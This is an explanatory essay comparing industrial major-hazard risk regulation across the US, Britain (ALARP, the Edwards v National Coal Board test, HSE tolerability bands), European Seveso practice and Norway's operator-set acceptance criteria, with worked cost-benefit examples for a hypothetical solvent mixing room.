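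The EPA's version of the hazard analysis contains one requirement that OSHA's lacks. According to *Process Hazard Analysis*, a copy of the rule from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the team must also look for safety gaps between the standards the plant was built to and the latest version of those standards. OSHA's five-yearly update only has to match the analysis to the current process, so a plant built in 1975 can have an up-to-date analysis of its 1975 design. The EPA added the comparison in 2024, and in March 2025 it announced that it would reconsider the 2024 amendments. The comparison measures the plant against current engineering practice, but the rule still sets no acceptable level of risk.

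### "All measures necessary" in Europe

European law developed after two accidents in the 1970s. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 workers in 1974, and a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin over the surrounding area in 1976. The first Seveso Directive followed in 1982, and the current one, Seveso III, dates from 2012. Britain put most of Seveso III into its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, known as COMAH.

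*Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (Rushton and Finch, 2018) quotes the two central duties. Regulation 5(1) requires an operator to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and reduce the harm from any that occur. Regulation 5(2) requires the operator to demonstrate to the authorities that it has done so. Neither regulation sets a numerical limit on risk. HSE interprets "all measures necessary" as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

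The operator starts from good practice, the measures that regulators recognise as the normal way to control a known hazard. *All Measures Necessary* (COMAH Competent Authority, 2016), the British regulators' guidance for their own inspectors, treats good practice as the minimum. The operator must also consider what more it could do and explain why it hasn't done it. If no good practice exists for the activity, the operator looks at comparable processes, and failing that it must justify its measures from first principles. The guidance mainly concerns accidents that harm the environment, but it applies the same general principles as for harm to people.

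According to Rushton and Finch, such a demonstration can be as short as a statement that good practice covers the whole activity and that the operator follows it. At its longest, it also identifies where good practice falls short, lists further measures, and gives a reason for each one the operator rejects. This can be difficult for an old plant, because there may be no record of why the designers considered it safe. The conclusion can also change when a measure becomes cheaper or better technology appears.

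A British inspector who came across the proposal to replace Chevron's carbon steel piping could ask why the operator had replaced only part of it, and would not first have to show that the risk of a rupture exceeded some figure. The operator would need a technically and economically sound answer. In a criminal court, the operator would have to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. An American inspector has to find a specific requirement that the company broke, which is why Cal/OSHA relied on a voluntary guideline.

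The British duty can also become stricter as industry practice improves. If some operators achieve a higher standard than the rest, inspectors may ask the others whether it has become good practice, although under COMAH Competent Authority guidance the best available controls don't automatically become compulsory. A fixed numerical limit on risk couldn't adjust in this way. The disadvantage for operators is that a plant that satisfied the inspector five years ago may not satisfy the next one.

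Operators can treat a demonstration as paperwork too. Rushton and Finch mention a safety report that went only to one manager and the control room, and ask how the company's leaders came to know and accept its contents. The duty to demonstrate lets the regulator challenge the operator's reasoning, but the company's leaders still have to read the demonstration.

### The same phrase in different countries

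The directive doesn't define how much is necessary, so national authorities decide this in different ways. The Netherlands uses the numerical limits in the table for the mixing room, including a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death per year for one person living near a plant. In Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, the limit is 1 in 100,000 at the plant boundary (the figure in that table) and 1 in 1,000,000 in residential areas, the same as the Dutch limit.

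French authorities sort accident scenarios into a matrix of probability against severity. Depending on the cell, they accept the scenario, expect the operator to look for further measures, or regard it as unacceptable. German regulators put more weight on whether the plant meets the current state of safety technology, and have traditionally avoided setting a general limit on the calculated probability of death. British regulators use HSE's bands, and may accept good practice alone where the risk is broadly acceptable.

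These differences can decide whether a plant passes. Suppose a plant exposes its nearest neighbour, in a residential area, to a 1 in 200,000 chance of death per year. That is five times the Dutch and Flemish limits. In Britain the risk falls in HSE's middle band, so the plant could keep running as long as the operator took every reasonably practicable measure. A German inspector would be more interested in the condition of the valves and pipes. In France the decision would depend on how likely each accident is and how many people it could reach, which can't be worked out from the neighbour's individual risk.

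## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

Under the British test, the owner of the mixing room must take every safety measure that is worth its cost, whereas a numerical limit would let her stop once her estimate of the risk fell below it. The law then lets her run the remaining risk unless it is extremely high. Safety engineers call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety at Work Act uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE takes to require the same thing.

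### Edwards v National Coal Board

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes mostly from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may omit a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

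This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under *Edwards*, an employer may have to pay for a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff, gives two examples that are easier than many real decisions. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

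*Edwards* also put the burden of proof on the employer. If an inspector thinks the mixing room needs a vapour detector, the owner has to show that its cost is grossly disproportionate. If the evidence is inconclusive, she has to buy it. Irish courts follow *Edwards* too. According to the Commission for Energy Regulation's *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* (2013), written for oil and gas companies in Ireland, the Irish Supreme Court put the burden on the company and considered the duty stricter than the ordinary duty of care.

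### The European Commission's challenge

In 2005 the European Commission took the United Kingdom to court because it thought British law excused employers too easily. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". The directive does not mention practicability, and its preamble says that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. The Commission argued that an employer is responsible for any harmful event at work unless something like force majeure caused it.

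The British government replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a risk-free one. It also pointed out that British employers are automatically liable under criminal law unless they can prove a narrow defence, and that courts ignore an employer's finances when judging that defence.

The dispute ended when the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). The judges held that the directive doesn't make employers liable regardless of fault. The Commission had also claimed that the British clause weakened the duty itself, but it conceded that employers don't have to eliminate all risk, and it never made clear what they do have to achieve. The judges ruled that it had therefore failed to prove its case.

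The ruling left the British clause in place without deciding that employers may weigh safety against money. In *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, Stewart (2007) complained of the ruling's "Delphic obscurity". McDonald, in *So far as is reasonably practicable*, thought the matter might not be over, because the opinion of the court's Advocate General could lead to a tougher test for employers. Anyone who says that a duty is absolute but doesn't require zero risk has to explain where the duty stops, which the Commission could not do.

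### Working through the test

The owner starts with good practice. HSE says that probably most of its judgements compare what a firm does with good practice. An employer who follows it rarely needs to calculate anything, because the people who established it already weighed the risks and costs. Earthing the solvent drums against static electricity would probably count as good practice, and the owner couldn't use a calculation to justify leaving it out. She also couldn't defend a bad practice by showing that the whole industry follows it.

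Next the owner lists what else she could do to reduce the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, expected that in most cases an operator could think of further measures short of shutting the plant. If several of the owner's ideas pass the test, she has to choose the one, or the combination, that leaves the lowest risk, even if a less protective one is much cheaper.

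Suppose a vapour detector that cuts the power would halve the risk of an explosion for 20 years. With 0.001 deaths expected per year in the room, the detector would avert 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01 deaths. At an illustrative £2 million per death averted, this is worth £20,000. If the detector costs £50,000, its cost is 2.5 times its benefit.

The disproportion factor is the number this ratio must exceed before the owner may refuse. She may refuse the detector if the factor is 2, but must fit it if the factor is 3.

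The £2 million is a round number. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the value of preventing a death as £1,336,800 in 2003, or twice that for cancer. This figure includes lost output and medical costs as well as the human loss. The withdrawn guidance used about £1.65 million for 2008, and the Irish regulator set a minimum of €2.4 million in 2013 prices. HSE says the British value rises each year with national income per person, so both British figures are out of date.

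The owner can count the cost of buying and maintaining the detector, training people to use it, and any shutdown needed solely to install it. She must subtract any savings, such as the cost of any building damage it would prevent. She can't count the cost of a luxury model or argue that her firm is too poor. Each row of the table shows how the ratio changes when she changes only the assumption listed.

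| Assumption | Benefit | Net cost | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | £20,000 | £50,000 | 2.5 |
| Future benefits discounted at 1.5% a year | £17,200 | £50,000 | 2.9 |
| Each explosion kills one worker and causes £1 million of damage | £20,000 | £40,000 | 2.0 |
| The risk is three times as high as she thought | £60,000 | £50,000 | 0.8 |
| She will close the room in four years | £4,000 | £50,000 | 12.5 |

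HSE warns that inputs to these calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that isn't a compelling reason to refuse, unless the employer used cautious figures. So at a factor of 2, an inspector could still challenge the owner's refusal.

The last row shows how ALARP differs from a fixed limit. Workers in a room with four years of use left face the same yearly risk as workers in a room with 20, but their employer could decline to install the detector even at a factor of 10. HSE accepts that an existing plant may be left with a higher risk than a similar new one, partly because it has a shorter remaining life and partly because adding equipment later costs more.

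### How much is "gross"?

Neither HSE nor the courts have set a formula for the disproportion factor. For major-hazard sites, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors to use a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, where the risk is close to broadly acceptable, at least 10 at the boundary with intolerable risk, and to rely on professional judgement in between. Nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry. HSE reports these as up to 3 for workers and, for members of the public, 2 at low risk and 10 at high risk.

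The mixing room is in between, and the owner could reasonably arrive at very different factors for it. Suppose she uses a factor of 2 for a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and 10 for 1 in 1,000, and draws a straight line between these points. On an ordinary scale, the line gives a factor of about 2.4 for her risk of 1 in 20,000, so she may refuse the detector. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in risk takes up the same distance, it gives about 6.5, so she must fit it. HSE prescribes neither method, and acknowledged in guidance it has since withdrawn that how the factor changes with risk was "still unclear".

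HSE's checklist includes an example of a much less likely accident, an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of it happening is 1 in 100,000 a year, and preventing it for the plant's remaining 25 years is worth £9,283. Even here, HSE considers it unlikely that the company would have to spend more than 10 times that amount, so the limit might be about £93,000. The company could probably refuse a measure that cost £150,000.

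The disproportion factor therefore partly determines how much risk is acceptable, as a threshold would. With a factor of 2, the risk in the mixing room can stay at 1 in 20,000 per worker, but with a factor of 3 it has to fall to 1 in 40,000. Whoever chooses the factor and the value of preventing a death is still deciding how much safety is enough. This decision is harder for the workers to see than a published limit would be.

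A threshold would also be steadier, because it wouldn't change with the price of safety measures. Under ALARP, if the price of the detector fell to £35,000, the owner would have to fit it even at a factor of 2, although nothing about her room had changed. This makes ALARP good at spreading cheap safety improvements, but it also means that two rooms can have quite different risks because one has more affordable options than the other.

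### The tolerability bands

On its own, the cost test would allow any level of risk if reducing it was expensive enough. HSE therefore applies the test between its published limits on an individual's yearly risk of death, which are stricter for the public than for workers.

| Band | Worker | Member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
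| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Take every measure whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep following good practice |

The numbers come from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which HSE revised in 1992 after public comments and an inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. The revised version bases them largely on risks that people already lived with. A yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more.

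HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It chose 1 in 1,000,000 as the lower boundary because people don't change their behaviour over risks of that size, such as electrocution at home.

This is a weak justification for the upper limits. Miners may have accepted a dangerous job because they had no better one, which doesn't show that the danger was reasonable. HSE wrote that experts alone shouldn't make the final judgement about which risks are tolerable. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit for people living near the plant. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, where it considered the figure broadly achievable, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit for large industrial plants.

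The bands are guidance rather than law. An employer commits an offence by failing to do what is reasonably practicable, and the courts ultimately decide what that means. Radiation is a partial exception, because the law limits doses to 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for members of the public. Under the model British regulators use, each millisievert adds about 0.005% to a person's lifetime chance of dying from cancer. A year at the worker's limit therefore adds about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from cancer, the same figure as HSE's upper boundary.

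People can also come to treat guidance as if it were law. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a taskforce's report to the Prime Minister, gives an example from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear safety in Britain. ONR converted the 1 in 1,000,000 boundary into a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people outside a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, and a single transatlantic flight adds 0.08. ONR uses the 0.02 figure to tell inspectors when to stop asking for further risk reduction, but the review reports that both companies and regulators treat it as a target to meet, at considerable cost.

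### How companies misuse the bands

Other industries have had trouble with the numbers too. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) describe mistakes they see as consultants to hazardous plants. They criticise the targets that companies derive from HSE's bands, but they don't object to the bands themselves and consider the limits for individuals clearly defined.

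Many of the mistakes occur in layer of protection analysis, a method for studying one possible accident at a time. An engineer estimates how often something could go wrong, allows for each safeguard that might stop it, and compares the result with a target frequency. If the result is too high, the size of the gap determines how reliable an additional safety system has to be. A wrong target therefore leads to too little protection or to an expensive, unnecessary system.

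Some firms mistakenly divide the risk limit for an individual by the number of people present. For example, if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one worker, they conclude that ten workers need a limit of 1 in 1,000,000. This confuses individual risk with societal risk, which needs its own criterion.

HSE's limits cover all the hazards a person faces, whereas the analysis covers one accident. If a site has ten possible accidents and allows each the full limit, a worker exposed to all ten could face ten times the limit. The usual remedy is to make the target for each accident ten times stricter. Stanley and colleagues apply this to societal risk and suggest that an accident that kills one person should happen at most once in 10,000 years at an existing site and once in 100,000 years at a new one. For an accident that kills ten people, both targets are ten times stricter.

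The consultants report that similar sites with similar hazards sometimes use targets that differ by orders of magnitude for no clear reason. A regulator who reads two such assessments can't easily tell which plant is safer, even if both companies say they follow HSE's criteria. Their evidence is their own experience, and they don't count how many firms make each mistake. They mainly recommend that every assessment state its criteria and explain where they came from.

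### When nobody proposes a measure

ALARP reduces risk only if someone thinks of a further measure. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors that risks are ALARP if neither they nor the operator can identify another measure that looks reasonable. An operator who overlooks a hazard, as Chevron's 2009 team overlooked corrosion at Richmond, will also overlook the measures that could control it.

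The operator also has a financial reason to keep the list short, since it pays for every measure that passes the test. HSE has tried to compensate by commissioning a database of risk reduction measures for its inspectors and another of the measures' costs, and by requiring face-to-face discussions with the operator where an accident could kill many people. These steps help less with hazards that nobody has recognised than with known ones, though a numerical limit has the same weakness.

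### Using the sums to remove protection

An employer can also use the same calculation to argue that an existing safeguard costs too much to keep, which safety specialists call "reverse ALARP". Suppose the owner of the mixing room has fitted the detector, and that its £50,000 cost was made up of £40,000 to buy it and £10,000 to maintain it, at £500 a year. Removing it now would save only the £10,000 of maintenance and give up £20,000 of benefit, so by this calculation the detector is worth keeping.

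If a safety inspection by an outside engineer reduces the risk by as much as the detector and costs £2,500 a year, it also comes to £50,000 over 20 years, but the owner could save the whole amount by cancelling it. With a factor of 2, the calculation would justify cancelling it. Reverse ALARP therefore threatens inspections, training and staffing more than it threatens equipment that a firm has already paid for.

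HSE's guidance limits this argument without ruling it out. Employers can't use cost-benefit analysis to avoid good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. HSE also expects employers to relax controls only in exceptional cases, such as when a substance proves far less toxic than people thought or far fewer people are at risk. But HSE lets a firm that chose to exceed the accepted standard return to it. That is probably sensible, because firms would be reluctant to try additional safeguards if they could never drop them. However, it means workers can't count on keeping protection beyond good practice.

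### New technology and the pressure to change the test

A new technology may have no good practice to start from, so the employer has to compare risks and costs from first principles. This requires estimating how likely an accident is, but a new technology has little or no accident record on which to base the estimate. The same difficulty affects proposals to apply ALARP to frontier AI.

Where the uncertainty is large, or the worst case could kill many people, HSE expects operators to err on the side of caution and adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight. If there is good reason to think that serious harm could occur, and the science is too uncertain to rule a measure out by cost-benefit analysis, inspectors will apply the precautionary principle. This approach doesn't specify how much caution is enough.

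Fingleton describes the opposite danger, in which regulators apply the good practice of an old design to a new one. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor type new to Britain, some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool. They cited a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design. One alternative involved a ramp that needed a 230-metre-long structure. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after considerable delay and expense. The report argues that good practice tends to become more demanding with each new plant even when the risk hasn't increased, and that this discourages new technology. It calls for operators to identify the relevant practices themselves, including those from other hazardous industries.

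The review also proposes abandoning the *Edwards* test. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes the review's recommendation that the law should ask whether a measure is proportionate, taking the level of risk into account, rather than whether it is grossly disproportionate. The change would affect workplaces well beyond the nuclear industry. It has some judicial support, since a judge in the UK's highest court described the gross disproportion test in 2011 as "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm had suggested essentially the same wording to the taskforce, so he is not a neutral observer. Under the proposed test, the owner of the mixing room could argue that £50,000 is too much to pay for £20,000 of benefit.

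For nuclear sites, the review goes further and recommends bringing back something close to a threshold. The government would define which risks are tolerable and direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons" not to. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is taking forward all of the review's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

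## Acceptance criteria set by the operator in Norwegian offshore petroleum

In Norway's offshore oil and gas industry, each operator has to choose its own upper limit of risk and compare its own risk analyses with that limit, whereas in Britain HSE chose the limits for employers. Some newer rules for AI share the Norwegian design. Norwegian operators have had this duty since 1991, so there is now a record of which limits companies choose and how much those limits affect what they build.

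### What section 9 requires

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024, enforces section 9 of Norway's Management Regulations. According to Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, the operator and any company responsible for running a mobile facility, such as a drilling rig, must set acceptance criteria for major accidents and for the environmental risk from acute pollution. A major accident is a sudden event, such as a large spill, fire or explosion, that leads to several serious injuries, deaths, serious environmental harm or the loss of major financial assets.

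Each company needs a criterion for the personnel on the facility as a whole and one for any group exposed to particular risk, since a low average across the crew could hide a dangerous job that only a few people do. Offshore, it also needs one for the loss of main safety functions, such as the load-bearing structure's ability to withstand a fire. The remaining criteria cover acute pollution and damage to third parties.

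The company must use these criteria to assess the results of its risk analyses. Under Havtil's guidance, each criterion must express an upper limit on acceptable risk, and the company must consider reducing risk further even when its results are within that limit. The guidance refers to section 11 of the Framework Regulations, which requires companies to reduce risk further "as far as possible". The industry reads this section as a reference to ALARP.

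The company must also follow specific safety rules, even if its calculated risk is below its limit. In *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* ("Should the regulator change its requirements for risk limits?"), Vinnem (2021) gives the example of free-fall lifeboats, which Norwegian rules require on offshore facilities. An operator couldn't justify fitting a cheaper type by showing that the total risk was still below its limit.

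An inspector can therefore object if the operator lacks a criterion, exceeds its own limit, or never looked for further improvements. Section 9 gives no figure that the inspector could use to call the limit itself too lax. A government-appointed expert group that included Vinnem noted in 2013 that neither the rules nor the regulator's practice provided for explicit approval of the risk analyses.

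### Why the operator sets the limit

*Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) connects the arrangement to Norway's internal control principle, under which the operator is fully responsible for identifying hazards and seeing that they are controlled. Vinnem reports that people in the industry commonly concluded from this that the authorities could order companies to define a tolerable risk but couldn't define it for them.

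Havtil gives a similar reason for how it writes rules in general. Heide (2024), a member of its staff, explains in the presentation *Revidert NORSOK Z-013 Risiko- og beredskapsvurdering* that the rules state the level of safety to achieve but not how to achieve it. This leaves companies free to choose their own solutions and reinforces their responsibility for safety. Section 9 goes further, because it also leaves the operator to choose the level.

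The authorities have also set some limits themselves. In 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating platform that housed offshore workers, capsized and killed 123 people. The following year the regulator introduced risk analysis for new platforms. Its guidelines let designers disregard certain types of accident if their probability was below 1 in 10,000 per year. The duty on operators to set their own criteria came ten years later, and the regulations still contain a design criterion of 1 in 10,000 for main safety functions. According to Vinnem, Norway is the only industrialised country with such explicit requirements for risk limits in offshore petroleum, although some developing countries, including Ghana, have copied them.

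### The limits that operators chose

Companies usually express the risk to their workers as a fatal accident rate (FAR), the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours spent aboard. Vinnem found that almost all Norwegian operators limit the average FAR for everyone on a production platform to 10. For the most exposed group, most of them use a limit of 20 and one uses 25.

Someone who spends a third of the year offshore is aboard for about 2,900 hours, so a FAR of 10 means a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 3,400. This is below HSE's upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, but nearly six times the explosion risk in the mixing room.

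In 2020, people spent about 55.5 million hours aboard Norwegian production platforms. At a FAR of 10, that would mean five or six deaths a year. Vinnem's report gives one death every two years, but this seems to be a slip, since it corresponds to a FAR of 1. The platforms had two fatal accidents from 2001 to 2020.

Accident records can make an industry look safer than it is, because a rare disaster may not happen in the 20 years they cover. Vinnem therefore also cites an estimate that allows for major accidents, which puts the FAR on production platforms at slightly more than 1, still about a tenth of the limit. He reports that the risk has fallen nearly tenfold, while the companies have not changed their limits for more than 20 years.

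Conventional platforms meet the limit so easily that, in Vinnem's view, it has little or no influence on their design. For many years, the strictest criteria for new platforms have been the authorities' requirements for robust structures.

The operators' limits could matter more on platforms without a permanent crew. Companies fit these platforms with few safety systems, and workers visit them a few times a year. The companies seem to reason that a high risk during a visit is tolerable because visits are rare. Vinnem calls this reasoning untenable because a maintenance worker could spend the whole year travelling between such platforms, facing the high risk throughout.

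It is hard to say whether the criteria have made the industry safer. In *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia*, a talk for the regulator's seminar on the subject, Haugen (2021) notes that safety improved greatly in the 40 years after Norway introduced the criteria. But he doesn't think scientific methods can isolate their effect, because the industry improved so many other things over the same period.

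### Should anyone set a limit?

In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) proposed doing without acceptance criteria. The common view in Norway had been that a risk analysis was meaningless without them. Aven and Vinnem thought companies would do better to choose safety measures by their cost-effectiveness, broadly understood. They described this approach as closer to the British ALARP principle than to Norwegian practice, but not a direct copy of ALARP.

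Suppose an operator sets a limit of 10 on the fatal accident rate (FAR), and a platform has a FAR of 2. The platform meets the limit, but that doesn't show whether a better fire wall would be worth buying. If the FAR were 11, the operator would have to bring it down to 10 even if the same money could save more lives on another platform. Without a limit, the operator would judge the fire wall the same way whether the FAR was 2 or 11.

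In 2012, Abrahamsen and Aven asked instead who should set the criteria if a country uses them. Starting from expected utility theory, which evaluates a choice by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability, they concluded that the authorities should, because criteria set by the industry would not in general serve the interests of society as a whole. The two papers are compatible, since Aven, who co-wrote both, could prefer no limits at all and still think that the authorities should set any limits that are used.

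The reason for the conflict of interest is that an accident often costs society more than it costs the company. A simple model, which isn't taken from the paper, shows what follows from this. Let p be the yearly probability of an accident. Assume that keeping the probability at p costs k/p per year, so that halving the risk doubles the cost of safety. If an accident costs L, the expected total cost per year is

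k/p + pL

The derivative with respect to p is −k/p² + L. Setting it to zero gives the cheapest level of risk:

p = √(k/L)

Suppose k is £100 and an accident costs the company £100 million. The company's total cost is lowest at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, where it spends £100,000 a year on safety and expects to lose another £100,000 a year to accidents. If an accident costs society as a whole 100 times as much, or £10 billion, the total cost to society is lowest at a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 10,000 per year. Moving to the lower risk would raise the company's yearly cost from £200,000 to about £1 million, but would cut society's from about £10 million to £2 million.

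A company that sets its own limit has no financial reason to choose 1 in 10,000. It may even choose a limit looser than 1 in 1,000, the level it intends to meet, so that it can change its plans if safety costs more than expected.

The size of the gap depends on invented numbers. If society lost only four times as much as the company, society's preferred risk would be half the company's, and a legislator might not think the difference worth a new rule. Fines and compensation would also narrow the gap by making the company pay for more of the harm. The model also depends on everyone knowing p, which is doubtful for rare accidents.

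The conflict may also be partly between one company and the rest of the industry. Vinnem argues that a severe blowout in the far north could lead politicians to heavily restrict Norwegian petroleum, or even close it down, within a few years. The whole industry should therefore want stricter environmental limits in the Barents Sea, but it hasn't proposed them, and the environmental risk there doesn't appear to be lower than in the North Sea. One possible explanation is that a company that tightened its own limit would bear the whole cost, while every other company would share the benefit.

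### "Trivial" verification

In 2020 the regulator asked the consultancy Proactima to examine whether the criteria still worked as intended. In its brief for the project, the regulator wrote that many risk analyses compare a result with the criteria even though the result is clearly well within them, and that companies largely use the analyses for "trivial" verification instead of learning how their systems could fail or comparing alternatives.

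The regulator published the resulting report, *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), in 2021. It judges the criteria by whether they secure a minimum level of safety and whether they help companies improve beyond it. The report acknowledges that an explicit upper limit has some advantages for the first aim, because it is easy to explain, makes decisions more consistent, and can stop managers from trading safety for short-term gains. The limit's main weakness is that a probability reveals little about the quality of the knowledge behind it. Two platforms can have the same calculated FAR even if one estimate is based on decades of data and the other mostly on guesses.

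On the second aim, Abrahamsen and colleagues conclude that numerical criteria generally don't encourage improvement. They describe weak criteria as the right choice from a business perspective, because ambitious ones would place "unnecessary" restrictions on the search for the best solution. They add that numerical criteria often lead managers to decide mechanically, checking a figure without considering the risk for themselves.

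They also qualify the argument for letting the authorities set the criteria. A regulator that wanted strict criteria would have to balance safety against other considerations too. Unless it could foresee what a strict limit would cost or prevent, it would probably have to settle for a fairly weak one. This doubt is reasonable, but a regulator, unlike the company, can at least take into account the losses that fall on the rest of society.

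Abrahamsen and colleagues also doubt that dropping the limits would be enough to make companies improve. Somebody would still need a motive to suggest further measures, as with ALARP in Britain. They report that, in practice, companies tend to decide on measures through ordinary management processes that weigh advantages against disadvantages, although the rules give safety more weight than these processes do.

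### Matching the criterion to the strength of knowledge

The 2020 report recommends different types of criteria depending on how much people know about the activity. Gerhard Ersdal, who worked for the regulator, turned this into a more practical test in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?* He asks whether different teams analysing the same risk would get the same result. The table shows his test alongside the type of criterion he recommends.

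| Strength of knowledge | Would different teams agree? | Example | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes, even with a free choice of method and data | A familiar type of platform in a familiar area, within its design life | Good practice or a numerical limit |
| Medium | Only if someone prescribes the method and data | A new area, or a new concept such as floating wind | A criterion in words, possibly with a numerical limit |
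| Weak | No, but the analysis can still give insight and help compare alternatives | A prototype with little data | Caution, with an emphasis on designs that can withstand surprises |

Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest a criterion expressed in words, under which the operator would have to argue that the risk is no higher than the level established in the industry today. The argument would have to cover the possible events and their consequences, the safety barriers, the probabilities, the state of knowledge and how well the facility would cope with the unexpected. A regulator could examine such an argument in more depth than a single number, but today's level of safety would satisfy the criterion, so it wouldn't push anybody to improve on that level.

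For the most familiar platforms, the report suggests replacing risk limits with specific design requirements drawn from experience, and using a qualitative analysis to check that a platform really is standard. The industry had already developed this idea in a project called RISP, partly because risk calculations often arrived after the main design decisions and forced late changes. Numerical limits would then be used only where people know enough to trust a risk estimate but don't yet have an established solution.

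Vinnem thinks the report abandons numbers too quickly. New designs often combine familiar components, and engineers may have good data on each of them. They can also make cautious assumptions, or set a stricter limit to allow for the uncertainty. When they compare two alternatives, some of the uncertainty affects both equally and cancels out. These points are strongest for new arrangements of known equipment, and weaker if the danger comes from a previously unseen interaction between the components.

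He also criticises RISP because he thinks it encourages people to assume that whatever has proved good enough in the past will remain so. The project's leaders replied that improvement gets no less attention under RISP than in traditional risk analysis, but partly conceded that it gets too little in traditional analysis.

### Four options for the rule

Vinnem wrote his report on his own initiative to supplement Proactima's, and added an option it had left out. The regulator then commissioned Proactima to compare all the options and published the result in 2024. That report, *Risikoakseptkriterier* (Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2023), assesses the options on matters such as safety, transparency, flexibility and the skills they require. The table gives the main arguments, including some from the earlier reports.

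| Option | Case for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The rules require no numerical criteria, but operators may set their own | It fits the operator's responsibility, suits new technology and directs analyses towards understanding the risk | It depends on competent companies that want to be safe, and outsiders may find decisions hard to follow |
| The authorities set some criteria, and operators need not add any | It keeps a common reference level where the authorities think one matters most | Companies may concentrate on the risks that have criteria |
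| Operators continue to set criteria, but must justify them | Everyone knows the system, and criteria help make decisions consistent | It tends to freeze safety at its present level |
| The authorities specify how strict operators' criteria must be, and tighten them over time | It pushes companies to improve, treats them equally and tells them what to expect | It may turn into a game with numbers, and is hard to apply when the estimates are poor |

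Aven and colleagues found advantages and disadvantages in every option and did not name a best one, because that would require a value judgement about which advantages matter most. Much depends on trust, since strict limits are an unnecessary constraint if companies and regulators share the same safety goals, but more useful if they don't. Companies would probably favour the first option, which gives them the most freedom.

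The assessment isn't fully independent of the earlier dispute, since Aven and two of his three co-authors had worked on the 2020 report. The four acknowledge that another group could have scored the options differently. The strictest option would have scored higher with assessors who believed that an objective level of risk exists and that analysts can estimate it precisely.

Vinnem ranked stricter limits from the authorities first, an improved version of the current system second, and criteria for design alone third. He advised against removing the requirement for criteria, although he and Aven had once proposed doing so. He explained that they had made that proposal when a few large operators ran the Norwegian fields and were willing to pay extra for safety. A refund scheme for exploration costs brought in many smaller companies from 2005, and the fall in oil prices around 2014 made everyone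 more concerned with costs. He expected that without limits, more companies would use cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from accepted practice.

Vinnem suggested enforcing stricter limits through the plan for development and operation, which a company must submit before it develops a field. The company would have to include its risk limits and the reasons for them, and the whole plan could be rejected if the limits were too weak. According to Vinnem, this plan is the only document in the process that the authorities formally approve. But the regulator would have to review the plans more actively. In two earlier projects he examined, its comments on the plan were very brief and didn't mention important uncertainties in the design.

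In January 2026, Havtil still gave 1 January 2018 as the date of section 9's last amendment, so the evaluations had not changed it. Havtil describes the 2024 report as part of the basis for its further work on the requirements. Aven and colleagues report that the revision of NORSOK Z-013, the industry's standard for risk assessment, takes up one idea from the evaluations, which is to combine numerical criteria for particular safety functions with arguments in words.

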